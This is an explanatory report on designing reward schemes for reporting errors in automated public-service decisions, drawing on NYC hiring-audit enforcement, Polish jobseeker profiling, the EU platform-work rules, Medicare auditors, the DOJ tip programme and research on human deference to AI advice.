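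The auditors also repeated the department's review of the published bias audits of 32 companies. The department had identified one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not followed its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

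| Method | What it found |
|---|---|
| Public complaints, over two years | Two complaints |
| The department's review of 32 companies | One problem |
| The auditors' review of the same 32 companies | At least 17 potential problems |

The 17 possible violations are unverified. The department doubted that violations were widespread and declined to investigate all 17 fully. The cases also concern whether companies followed the audit rules, such as those on the auditor's independence or the data used, not whether anyone was wrongly rejected.

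The sample probably left out some of the worst offenders, because it included only companies that researchers and the ACLU already knew had published an audit. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) found published audits at 18 of 391 employers, or about 5%. The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law, since some will not have used such software and others may have decided that theirs didn't count. An employer can decide this if, for instance, it gives the software's score no more weight than its other criteria, and outsiders usually can't check.

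Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) found only 116 published audits from the law's first 16 months. Galdón-Clavell cites a finding that 96% of published audits reported ratios that would pass a common US test for discrimination, but employers with bad results may not have published them.

The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain. A likely reason is that rejected applicants seldom have anything to complain about except the rejection. An error bounty would give people a reason to search company websites for missing or defective audits, and an adjudicator could check most reports from public documents. But the bounty would mostly uncover paperwork problems. The city would still need paired tests or access to the software to find out whether it treats similar people differently.

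The department's resources have since grown. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division, announced in September 2026, of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help the department build cases.

### When caseworkers can overrule the ranking

Public employment services have used software to decide how much help each unemployed person gets. Some of its errors are easy to prove. If the software has the wrong age or misses five years of work, an adjudicator can correct the entry and run the software again. It is harder to prove a forecast wrong. If someone rated "low chance" finds work a month later, that doesn't prove the rating was wrong, because some people with a low chance do find work. An adjudicator can therefore judge the forecasts only over many cases. Even then, the help people receive may also affect whether they find work.

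Poland used such a system from 2014 to 2019. It gave each piece of personal information a score from 0 to 8 and used the total to place people in one of three profiles, according to GISWatch, an annual review of digital rights. *Profiling von Arbeitslosen*, published by the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile could get less of the usual help and were more likely to be single mothers, disabled or from rural areas.

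Caseworkers could change the profile, but they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. In a government evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, so the low rate of changes does not mean that all caseworkers trusted the system.

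Caseworkers probably had many errors to correct. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the system used unreliable data and a badly applied psychological model. The true error rate is unknown, but at a hypothetical 5%, caseworkers would have needed to change 500 in every 10,000 profiles. They changed fewer than 100. Some staff may also have altered a person's answers to get the profile they wanted, which would not have counted as overruling the software.

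Panoptykon gave several reasons why staff rarely intervened, including lack of time and fear of their supervisors' reaction. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) later studied the same system in *How Context Matters* and found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all affected how well staff could oversee it. A caseworker who changed a profile took on extra work and some risk, and gained nothing personally. A paid reviewer outside the job centre would have more time and less to fear. But paying reviewers only for changed profiles would reward them for finding fault with correct ones.

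Austria's employment service planned to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work, using information that included gender and care duties. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues' *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) explains that an employee would have confirmed or corrected every prediction. The service ran a short pilot in autumn 2018, but legal objections stopped the system before it went live, so these checks were never tested in normal use. No comparable correction rate from the pilot seems to have been published.

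### Work on platforms

Delivery and taxi apps are mostly private, but governments increasingly regulate how they make decisions about workers. Some of those decisions leave strong evidence. If an app suspends a courier for failing to deliver a meal, location data may show that he waited outside the customer's door for six minutes. But a courier who is offered fewer orders can't tell whether the software has marked him down or business is slow. Only the company, or someone else with data from many couriers, can check by comparing his orders with theirs.

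The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives workers a way to contest important decisions. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension or a refusal to pay. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the software or no longer using it.

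That last duty is valuable because it means addressing the cause of an error as well as the individual case. Australia's benefit office failed to address the cause after its tribunal losses. But the platform reviews its own decision, so a worker may still need a court or labour inspector to settle the dispute.

A decision attributed to a person may also have been made almost entirely by software. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam considered Uber's decisions to close the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud. Uber said staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement had been little more than symbolic. To detect this, a regulator could check how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software.

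New York is trying another way to collect evidence. In September 2026 the delivery company DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million to settle the city's claims that it had underpaid workers or paid them late. WilmerHale reports that the company must also support a system that lets workers send information about their trips directly to the city's new data division. Workers don't appear to earn a reward for this. The division could combine records from thousands of couriers to find patterns that one courier's records might not show.

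EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on a count by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Sweden had introduced parts of it. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had listed only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia, and noted that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law.

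The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it into national law. A courier in Germany can use EU data protection law to ask for human review of some fully automated decisions, but cannot yet hold the platform to the Directive's two-week deadlines. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and the court can fine them, but this usually takes years.

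## Choosing whom to pay and setting the reward

People who notice an error in a public service often can't get the records that would prove it, and the people who hold those records may be worse off if they report it. A reward won't help someone who can't get the evidence needed to claim it, so the designer of a scheme has to decide who can see the records as well as how much to pay.

### Who notices what

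| Group | What they can notice | Records they need | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people | Facts about themselves that the office has wrong | Their own file and the reasons for the decision | They gain from a correction whether or not they are right |
| Advisers | The same mistake in several clients' letters | Clients' files, with consent | They may pick the cases that pay best over the clients who most need help |
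| Independent professionals, such as doctors or retired caseworkers | Misapplied rules, poor medical judgements, gaps between groups | A sample of files, or a large dataset | They may hope for more work from the agency or its software supplier |
| Agency staff | Known faults and shortcuts that never appear in a file | They already have them | They could cause errors, save them up or pass them to a friend |
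| General public | Faults in public websites and chatbots | None, for public tools | They may have a grudge against whoever they report |

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) examines cases in which ordinary users investigated software without knowing how it worked. Small business owners on Yelp worked together to check whether its review filter was biased against firms that didn't advertise there. Users of Booking.com looked into its ratings after noticing scores they didn't expect. The researchers also describe a development team that spent many months dealing with gender and racial bias in software that captions photographs. The team learned only after the launch that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches.

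These cases show that users can notice faults that specialists miss, but they don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose cases in which users had already noticed something. The users could also experiment, for example by uploading another photograph to see how Twitter's tool cropped it. Claimants would find this harder, because submitting a second claim under a different surname may be fraud, and most claimants never see a stranger's letter to compare with their own.

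Advisers see many people's letters, so they are often the best people to pay to find patterns. Shen and colleagues suggest that users are most effective when they discuss what they have seen and test each other's suspicions. A bounty that pays only the first person to report a fault gives everyone a reason to keep quiet until they have proof. The scheme could instead let an adviser register a suspicion, invite others to add matching cases, and divide the reward among those whose cases helped prove it.

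Some errors take training to see. Maria Lopes could tell that the wages on her record weren't hers, but few claimants could tell that an assessor had misread a scan or that a formula used last year's rates. A professional who reads the files can spot these errors without waiting for a complaint.

In the United States, the law may limit what such a professional can do. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, explain that federal rules reserve decisions on some benefits for "merit staff", civil servants protected from political interference. Other rules tell states to outsource their technology, so states are unsure what software is allowed to do. A state that hired outside reviewers would be safest letting them recommend corrections and leaving the decisions to civil servants, but it would need enough civil servants to make them. Ho and colleagues report that during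 the pandemic one state estimated it needed at least three times as many staff to handle unemployment claims, but its staff grew by only 42%.

Agency staff often know about a fault first, but a reward for each error would give them a reason to let errors through. Existing schemes that reward people for reporting fraud handle similar conflicts by making some people ineligible. Osmani (2025), in *Billions Recovered Through The IRS Whistleblower Program*, reports that the US tax authority pays nothing to people who learned the facts through their duties as federal employees, or to anyone who got the information from an ineligible person. Without the second exclusion, an official could have a relative claim the reward.

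A complete ban would also leave a caseworker whose manager ignores a warning with nowhere else to take it. The US fraud-tip programme launched in October 2026 generally excludes companies' compliance and audit staff, but Ballard Spahr's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program Offering Payouts Before Convictions* describes exceptions, including one for cases where at least 120 days have passed since an internal report. A benefit office could similarly have staff report faults internally as part of their job, without a bonus, and let them go to the outside adjudicator if nothing had changed after 120 days.

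### Giving people access to the evidence

The simplest form of access is letting people see their own files. Maria can ask for hers and let her adviser read it. The consent form should specify the disputed decision and how long the adviser may keep the papers. Even a person's own file may contain someone else's information. Maria's includes the other woman's wages, so the office would have to hide the employer's name but leave enough detail for Maria to see that the wages aren't hers.

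Reviewers who look for errors nobody has complained about need access to other people's files. The agency can let them read the files on its computers, block copying and log every file they open. Removing names protects claimants but can hide the error. If the office had blacked out the names, dates of birth and tax numbers in Maria's file, no reviewer could have spotted the mix-up. The office could keep these details hidden and show only whether they matched, such as "name matches, date of birth matches, tax number does not".

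Outsiders can also search records without seeing them. England's OpenSAFELY service lets approved researchers write their analysis using dummy data, then runs it on real patients' records and gives the researchers only the checked results. Similarly, an adviser who suspected the matching rule could ask the benefit office to count the payments it had stopped after a match on name and date of birth alone. The adviser would learn that there were 400, but not whose payments they were. Someone independent should supervise the search to make sure the office runs it honestly.

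Testers can use invented cases, which don't require any real person's data. Ho and colleagues tested the chatbots that US states provide for people claiming benefits and found weaknesses that had gone largely unexamined. Members of the public or paid testers could do similar work without access to claimants' files.

### Five payment rules

Suppose the other Maria Lopes was also claiming housing benefit. The faulty match cost the first Maria £3,000 in benefit and led the office to overpay the second by £3,000. An adviser reports both errors, and an adjudicator confirms them. The adviser's earnings depend on the payment rule (the rates are invented).

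| Payment rule | For Maria's lost benefit | For the other woman's overpayment | What the rule neglects |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 per case read | £20 | £20 | Care, since a quick glance earns as much as a proper check |
| £200 per verified error | £200 | £200 | Difficult cases, and proof that a decision was right |
| £5,000 for the best report of the year | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Ordinary errors, and everyone who comes second |
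| 20% of money recovered | Nothing | £600, if she can repay it all | Every wrongful denial |
| By severity, from £50 to £500 | £500, because she fell behind with the rent | £50 | Small errors, even if they affect thousands of people |

Of these rules, only a fee per case pays reviewers for reading correct decisions, so a random audit needs it. To discourage skimming, the agency can include files with known errors and stop hiring reviewers who miss too many. It should also include difficult files that were decided correctly, or reviewers will learn that objecting is the safer choice.

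A reward for each verified error directs effort towards files that look wrong. It also means that five reports of the same mistake earn five times as much as one report explaining its cause. An adviser who has found a faulty matching rule could report one affected client a month for years instead of reporting the rule. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a paper on law enforcement, describes a similar problem in which enforcers paid by the number of offenders they catch may hold back because they expect strong deterrence to reduce their income. An office can avoid this by paying more for a report that identifies the cause than the reporter could earn by submitting the cases separately.

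Prizes suit an open-ended search for unfamiliar faults, where the best report may be worth far more than the tenth best. Most winners of past contests had technical backgrounds, and an adviser with 30 clients waiting is unlikely to enter.

Paying more for severe errors can correct the worst effects of a flat rate, but the office has to choose carefully how to measure severity. If it ranks errors by the sum involved, a missing £30 a week will look trivial, though it may be a family's food money. A scale based on consequences, such as lost housing or days without income, is fairer but gives reporters a reason to exaggerate. The office should publish examples for each level before anyone files a report. It should also multiply the size of a small error by the number of people it affects. Otherwise, people will have little reason to report a rounding fault that takes £2 a month from 100,000 claimants.

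Most schemes will need a mixture of payment rules, because no single rule covers everything. A reviewer could earn £20 per file, plus a bonus when a second reader who hasn't seen the first verdict agrees with it. The bonus should be the same whether both readers find an error or both find the decision correct.

### Paying enforcers from the fine

The economists Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed letting private firms catch and prosecute offenders and keep the fines. One attraction was that this would discourage bribery. An inspector on a fixed salary might accept £500 to overlook a £5,000 fine, but an inspector who would receive the £5,000 has no reason to settle for less. Under the proposal, an enforcer who lost a case would pay the defendant's legal costs.

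Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, argued that such enforcers would enforce the law too much. Suppose an offence causes £1,000 of harm. If the state caught every offender, a fine of £1,000 would be about right. Catching everyone is expensive, so the state could instead catch one in ten and fine each of them £10,000. The average penalty per offence would still be £1,000, and the state would spend far less on investigation.

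Private firms would instead spend more on enforcement, even though the state raised the fine to save money on it. Each conviction would now be worth £10,000 to them, so new firms would join in until catching one more offender cost about £10,000. Together, they would catch far more than one in ten offenders.

Paying a contractor a share of the money collected on wrongful awards can create an incentive to call mistakes fraud. Under Michigan's fourfold penalty for unemployment fraud, a contractor paid 20% of everything collected could have earned up to $1,000 by calling a $1,000 overpayment fraud, but only $200 by calling it a mistake.

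Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, showed that private enforcers can also do too little. They work only if the fines cover their costs, and an offender can't pay more than they own. When the harm is very large, society should deter nearly everyone, but then few offenders are left to fine and catching them is expensive. Private firms would stop well before that point, even if they could do the work more cheaply than the state.

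Wrongful denials are an extreme case of this, because the harm may be large and there is no recovered money to pay the reporter. Polinsky also considered paying enforcers an amount other than the fine. If private enforcement is cheaper than public enforcement and enforcers compete, the right payment can produce the best result. In principle, then, a government can use its ordinary budget to reward people for finding wrongful denials and base the reward on the value of the correction.

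Some of the theory's other assumptions fit benefit decisions badly. The basic models treat offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the expected fine. A benefit office doesn't usually choose to make errors, and a fine on the office would come out of public money. Charging the budget of the unit responsible might still get a manager's attention, but it might also lead the unit to dispute every report. The basic version of Landes and Posner's model also assumes that only the guilty are convicted, but in benefit cases many reports will be mistaken.

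In the theory, anyone can also enter the market and claim an offence by being the first to prove it. With benefit files, the office controls the records and so decides who enters, which weakens Becker and Stigler's answer to bribery. A professional who could earn £200 by reporting an awkward error might keep quiet to protect a £20,000 contract with the same office. The office should therefore not choose the reviewers or renew their contracts.

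Victims also have their own reason to act. Maria stood to regain £3,000, far more than any likely reward, but at first she did nothing because she assumed the office was right. A larger reward would not have corrected that assumption. For people in her position, a clear letter and free advice will probably do more than a bounty.

### The reporter's sum

Even a reporter who believes an error exists may not find it worth reporting. Suppose a report takes £40 worth of someone's time and has a 10% chance of success. Ten reports cost £400 and produce one reward on average, so the reward must be £400 for the reporter to break even:

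£40 ÷ 10% = £400

A rejected report costs the reporter the same £40 and earns nothing. If each report has a 10% chance of success, ten in a row will all fail about 35% of the time, so a person who can't afford that risk needs a reward of more than £400, or better odds. The office can improve the odds cheaply by giving proper reasons in its decision letters. If that raised the chance of success to 25%, a reward of £160 would cover the reporter's costs on average.

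Now suppose software can write the report for £1. At a reward of £400, filing pays whenever the chance of success is above 0.25%:

£1 ÷ £400 = 0.25%

At that rate, 399 of every 400 reports would be wrong. Because the cost of filing has fallen while the reward has stayed the same, the adjudicator would have to deal with a large number of poor reports.

The office could require a deposit of £20, which the reporter gets back only if the report succeeds. If *p* is the chance of success, the reporter breaks even when the expected reward equals the cost of writing plus the expected loss of the deposit:

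400*p* = 1 + 20(1 − *p*)

A small deposit raises the software's threshold twentyfold, to 21 ÷ 420, or 5%. It also raises the threshold for the person who spends £40 of time, from 10% to about 14%. To bring that person's threshold back to 10%, the office would have to increase the reward to £580, which would lower the software's threshold to 3.5%.

Losing £20 is harder for some people than for others, which the calculation leaves out. A company that files thousands of reports can treat it as a business expense, but a claimant whose benefit has stopped may not have £20, so a deposit would keep out some of the people with the strongest cases. The office could exempt anyone who reports an error in a decision about themselves. It could also allow each recognised advice agency a number of reports without a deposit, and renew that allowance as long as enough of the reports succeed. Finally, it could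 return the deposit whenever a report was wrong but reasonable.

A company could exploit these exemptions by recruiting claimants and filing in their names. The office can reduce the damage by limiting each person to one free report per decision, and by paying the reward for a claimant's own case to the claimant or their chosen adviser, not to a software firm.

### Do higher rewards find more errors?

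Experiments with software suggest that paying people to find a model's mistakes can work when someone can check the answer quickly. In *Beat the Machine*, Joshua Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost studied models that sort web pages, for example to keep advertisements away from hate speech. They looked for "unknown unknowns", cases where the model is confident but wrong. Ordinary checks can easily miss these because reviewers usually concentrate on cases where the model's confidence is low.

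Researchers asked paid online workers to submit web pages that would fool a model. Workers received a small sum for each page and a bonus if the model got it wrong, and the bonus grew with the size of the model's mistake. The workers found more errors than standard testing did, and many more in which the model had been confident. The errors tended to cluster, which suggested that the model had failed to learn whole topics.

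A public scheme could use the same principle and pay most for errors that its other checks would miss. It would then pay more for an error in a decision that the software had marked "no review needed" than for one in a decision already waiting for an official. However, someone who suspects that a disability decision is wrong needs medical records and perhaps weeks of work, whereas a worker can find a suitable web page in minutes and other people can agree fairly easily on whether it contains hate speech.

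A later experiment shows why reported errors need checking. In *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Yixin Nie and colleagues paid people to write sentences that a language model would misjudge. The model had to say whether each sentence followed from a short text, contradicted it or did neither. Writers could keep trying and earned a bonus only if other people confirmed the mistake. The model was wrong on 18.5% of attempts according to the writers' own answers, but other people confirmed a mistake on only 9.5%. About half of the apparent errors were therefore not confirmed, even though the writers knew their answers would be checked.

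Security bounties offer better evidence on the effect of reward size. Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, studied companies' bounty programmes on the platform HackerOne. They estimated that a 10% higher reward brings in only 1% to 2% more valid reports (an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2). Many hackers also work for experience, reputation or enjoyment.

If the same were true of benefit errors, raising rewards would be an expensive way to get more reports. Suppose a scheme pays £200 for each of 100 verified errors, or £20,000 in total. With an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the reward would raise the number of verified errors to about 115 and the total cost to £46,000. The extra 15 would cost more than £1,700 each, mostly because the scheme would also pay double for the first 100.

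A larger reward for one type of error may work better. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), by Serena Wang and colleagues, some of them at Google, looked at what happened after Google raised its rewards in July 2024, by up to 200% for the most serious flaws. The company received more high-value reports, some from experienced researchers who had shifted their attention and others from skilled newcomers. This is compatible with the HackerOne result, since people can move towards better-paid flaws without doing much more work in total.

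Neither study covers debt advisers or claimants. An adviser who earns a salary from a charity may respond more to a grant that pays for two extra days a week than to a higher reward per case. A scheme could test this by offering different regions different rewards for six months.

### Medicare's contingency-fee auditors

Since 2005, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, has paid private auditors a share of the value of the errors they find. These recovery audit contractors check claims that Medicare has already paid. If a contractor decides that a hospital charged too much, Medicare takes the money back and gives the contractor a percentage, which was mostly between 9% and 12.5% under the contracts of the early 2010s.

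The contractors also earn a fee when they find that Medicare paid too little, so in principle they have a reason to look for both kinds of error. In the 2013 financial year, however, Medicare collected $3.65 billion in overpayments that the contractors had found and returned $102 million in underpayments, less than 3% of the total.

Overpayments are probably much more common than underpayments, because hospitals employ people to make sure they claim everything they can, so the gap doesn't prove that the contractors ignored underpayments. But a percentage fee also gives contractors a reason to look for large errors. A contractor who shows that a hospital should have treated a patient without admitting them may cancel an $8,000 bill and earn $800 at a 10% fee. Finding that the same hospital had undercharged by $50 would earn $5, less than the cost of reading the file. The contractors don't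 look for errors in bills that Medicare has refused altogether, just as the US payment error rate for food assistance leaves out households that were refused.

Hospitals complained that the fees turned auditors into bounty hunters. As the main safeguard, a contractor must return its fee if the hospital wins on appeal. In the trial that began in 2005, this rule covered only the first level of appeal, so a contractor could keep its fee after losing at a later one. The permanent programme extended the rule to every level. Medicare later decided to delay paying the fee until the second level of appeal was over.

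Requiring contractors to return their fees penalizes them for wrong findings only if someone appeals. The US health department's inspector general found that providers appealed only about 6% of the overpayments that contractors identified in 2010 and 2011, and won about 44% of those appeals. At those rates, contractors would have lost about 26 fees per 1,000 findings. They kept the fees for the 940 findings that were not appealed, some of which may also have been wrong.

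Benefit claimants have no billing department to appeal for them. If a contractor wrongly cut 100 people's benefits and seven of them appealed and won, it would return seven fees and keep the other 93. It loses little even on those seven, because it only returns money it should never have received. A stronger rule would check a random sample of the contractor's findings, whether or not anyone appealed, and reduce its fee on all cases according to the share that were wrong. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, similarly recommended in 2015 that fees depend partly on how often appeals overturned a contractor's findings.

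### The US fraud-tip programme

Paying informants a share of the money recovered also leaves out small cases. Under Justice Department guidance from 2024, informants who report certain corporate crimes can receive an award only if the government collects more than $1 million in forfeited assets. Legal 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026) puts the maximum award at 30% of the first $100 million. Tax informants usually get 15% to 30%. In the 2024 financial year they received $123.5 million out of $474.7 million collected, according to Osmani's figures. They are paid only after the taxpayer has used up every appeal.

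The Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program instead pays $10,000 to $30,000 for a qualifying tip, once prosecutors bring criminal charges. The Justice Department (2026) argues that people will come forward sooner if they know roughly how much they will get and when. The program sets no minimum loss, and Benesch's *Cash At Indictment* (2026) notes that even a tip about a failed fraud can qualify. The Treasury has committed $25 million, which would pay for between 833 and 2,500 awards if it were spent on nothing else.

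A fixed sum makes small frauds worth reporting. Legal 500 mentions a concern that the programme will attract tips about minor cases and distract investigators from large ones. Baker (2026) argues in *The Joker's Wild* that the programme largely duplicates existing reward schemes, but accepts that the long delays in those schemes are a real problem for people who risk their careers by speaking up.

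The early payment is the most disputed part. Benesch, a law firm, objects that a grand jury approves charges after hearing only the government's side, so the programme pays for accusations nobody has yet tested. *The DOJ's Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, advises defence lawyers to find out whether a witness applied for a reward, since the money may have biased their evidence. Bias is less of a risk in an error bounty that relies on documents such as Maria's payslips, which prove the same thing whoever earns the £200.

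A scheme can still pay quickly without paying for untested claims. It could give the reporter £40 to cover their time when an adjudicator finds that the report deserves investigation, and the rest of the reward after the office has had a chance to reply.

The first award shows why the rules should also specify who chooses the recipients. It went to Nick Shirley, a YouTuber who supports Trump and had made a viral video alleging fraud at childcare centres in Minnesota. State officials called some of his claims misleading and exaggerated, though a woman whose centre he had featured later pleaded guilty to fraud. The Straits Times' *Trump promises cash for fraud tips as he awards right-wing YouTuber* reported that it was not immediately clear how he had been selected. Trump said he would decide the awards himself, but the published terms leave them to the Justice Department. Whoever decides,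 an unsuccessful informant can't appeal.

Under the programme, the department can disqualify people who knowingly give false information, ban repeat offenders and prosecute them, according to IBTimes UK's *US Offers Up to $30,000 for Government Fraud Tips*. These penalties deter people from lying, but not from sending honest tips with little basis, because they lose almost nothing by doing so.

National Law Review's *DOJ Fraud Division Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program Offering Fast-Track Payments* explains that the tips can concern food assistance and unemployment benefits, although health and care fraud have priority. Someone who reports a shopkeeper for cheating the food assistance programme could therefore earn at least $10,000, but would earn nothing for proving that the programme's software wrongly refused 500 families, because a wrongful refusal isn't fraud. With the same $10,000,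 a state could pay $200 each for 50 verified wrongful refusals.

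## Verifying a reported error

Someone has to confirm that a refusal was wrong before the scheme pays for the report. If the checkers are too lenient, the scheme pays for errors that don't exist, and the office may change decisions that were right. If they are too strict, claimants go without money they are owed and advisers stop reporting errors.

### The procedure

1. Before it takes any reports, the scheme publishes a written standard of error. For Maria Lopes's benefit, an error is any payment that differs from what the rules require on the true facts, and the rules count only her own earnings.
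2. The reporter identifies the decision, explains what is wrong with it and sends at least one supporting document, such as a payslip, with the claimant's consent.
3. A clerk checks whether anyone has already reported the same decision.
4. A trained reader sifts out reports that would fail even if everything in them were true, such as a complaint that the benefit is too low for anyone to live on. The same reader marks urgent cases.
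5. An adjudicator works out what the decision should have been, without seeing what the software or the official decided, and records the answer. Only then does the adjudicator look at the original decision and search for the cause of any difference.
6. The adjudicator sends written reasons to the reporter, the claimant and the office.
7. The reporter has a fixed time, perhaps four weeks, to appeal to a second adjudicator who took no part in the first decision. The office should have the same right.
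8. The office corrects the decision and sends the adjudicator proof.
9. The scheme pays the reporter.

These checks may take weeks, and Maria is already behind with the rent. If the first reader sees good evidence that someone has lost their income, home or care, the office should restore the payment at once, before the adjudicator decides. A dispute over a £200 reward should never delay £3,000 of benefit. If the adjudicator later finds that the office was right, the office can stop the payment again, but it shouldn't reclaim the money from someone who told the truth. A fault in dispatch software is more urgent, and scheme staff should telephone the dispatch centre the same day.

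The correction also shouldn't depend on whether the reporter qualifies for a reward. A caseworker barred from the scheme, or an adviser whose report arrives second, may earn nothing, but the claimant is still owed the money.

Two reports about Maria's payment are duplicates, but a report about another claimant affected by the same matching rule counts as new because that claimant also needs a correction. The scheme may pay less for such a report once it knows the cause. Reporters may suspect that the scheme invents earlier reports to avoid paying, so it should log the time of every report and give anyone whose report is rejected as a duplicate the date and an anonymised summary of the earlier one.

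A written standard for bias is harder to draft than one for a benefit payment. Kucenko and colleagues describe the scoring guide that Twitter gave entrants in its 2021 contest. Stereotyping and under-representation earned more points than economic or reputational harm, and the score rose with the severity of the harm and the number of users affected. Entrants scored their own work before the judges did. The Algorithmic Justice League objected that Twitter never published the winners' scores, so outsiders couldn't see how the judges had applied the guide. A benefit scheme should publish its decisions, with names removed, so that advisers can better judge whether a new report is worth preparing.

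### Who should not adjudicate

The official who made the decision shouldn't judge a report about it, and neither should that official's manager, because accepting the report would mean admitting their own mistake. The software's supplier shouldn't judge it either, because it has a contract to protect. Anyone who will share the reward has a reason to accept the report, so they shouldn't judge it. That includes other staff at the adviser's charity if the charity keeps the money. The scheme should pay adjudicators the same fee whether they accept or reject a report.

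A conflict of interest also arises when rewards come out of the adjudicator's budget, because each rejection leaves more money for other work. A separate reward fund removes that incentive, but an adjudicator with too many reports to review will still be tempted to reject them.

Seeing the software's explanation first may bias even an adjudicator with no stake in the result. In Maria's case, someone who first reads "payment stopped: change in earnings" may look for evidence that her earnings changed. The scheme can hide that line and supply only her payslips, her claim and the tax authority's records. It can't hide everything the software did, because the records include the other woman's wages. Once the adjudicator has worked out the correct payment, the details of the match will help to show how those wages got there.

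### How many accepted reports are real

Suppose a scheme receives 1,000 reports, of which 5% are valid, and a checker accepts 90% of the valid reports and 5% of the invalid ones. The checker accepts 45 of the 50 valid reports and about 48 of the 950 invalid ones. Only about 49% of the accepted reports are valid, because invalid reports outnumber valid ones 19 to 1.

The scheme can require two checkers to agree that a report is valid. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept a valid report 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and an invalid one 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). About 94% of accepted reports will be valid, but the scheme will reject 19% of the valid reports it receives. A third checker who settles disagreements would recover most of those.

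| Rule | Valid reports accepted, out of 50 | Invalid reports accepted, out of 950 | Share of accepted reports that are real | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 45 | 47.5 | 49% | 1,000 |
| Two must agree | 40.5 | 2.4 | 94% | About 1,090 |
| Two out of three | 48.6 | 6.9 | 88% | About 2,100 |

The second rule needs few extra readings because the second checker reads only the reports that the first accepted. Under the third rule, two checkers read every report and another reads the roughly 99 reports they disagree on. A scheme might use the second rule for rewards and the third for corrections, since rejecting a valid report does more harm to the claimant than to the reporter.

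These results depend heavily on the validity rate. If 15% of the reports were valid, 76% of those accepted by the same single checker would be valid. A scheme with the same staff can therefore get worse at confirming errors because more weak reports arrive.

#### When checkers share a mistake

Two checkers who have learned the same faulty rule will both accept the same invalid reports. If the second checker repeats half of the first one's false acceptances, about 24 invalid reports are accepted, and the share of accepted reports that are real falls from 94% to 63%. If the two always make the same mistakes, the share falls to 49%, the same as with one checker.

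Staff in public offices often make the same mistakes because they work from the same guidance. When flawed guidance led to false overpayments of carer's allowance, a second official who followed it correctly would have upheld the first one's wrong decision. Checkers may also trust the same misleading document or ask the same AI system to summarise the file. A second checker who can see the first one's verdict may simply agree with it.

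The scheme's staff can measure how often checkers make the same mistakes by planting reports with known answers. If each checker wrongly accepts 5% of planted invalid reports and their mistakes are independent, two checkers should both accept about one in 400. If they both accept ten in 400, they share a weakness, and staff can read those ten reports to identify it. It may then help to pair checkers with different training, such as a welfare rights lawyer and a retired caseworker.

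### Do checkers defer to the software?

People reviewing the same case often disagree, even when no software is involved. In a trial published in 2017, Daniel Ho had food safety inspectors in King County, Washington, visit restaurants in pairs. Each pair saw identical conditions, but the two inspectors reached different results 60% of the time. Jürgen Barth and colleagues reviewed 23 studies that same year and found that doctors and other experts often disagreed about the same person's capacity to work. A disputed disability assessment therefore probably needs more than one checker, though one careful checker may be enough for a wage mix-up.

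Checkers who see the software's answer may agree with each other more often, but some of that agreement may come from copying the answer. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job applicants with help from a simulated AI system. People who had no recommendations, or neutral ones, chose white and non-white applicants about equally often. When the recommendations were severely biased, people followed them about 90% of the time. In a European Commission study published the same year, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

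Training may not stop people from being misled by an AI's errors. In a small trial in Pakistan in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave doctors AI advice about invented patients. All the doctors had taken a course in using AI, but those whose advice included deliberate errors scored 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had none.

People can spot errors better when they have other information about a case. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused some wrong risk scores to be displayed. Staff also had the caller's account and the family's records. They were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

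Checkers seem to defer less to software if they record their own answer before seeing the software's, but they also seem less likely to accept its correct answers. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong.

An adjudicator of reported errors should accept that drawback. In the example of 1,000 reports, the original decision was right in 950, so a checker who always agreed with the software would be right 95% of the time but would never find an error.

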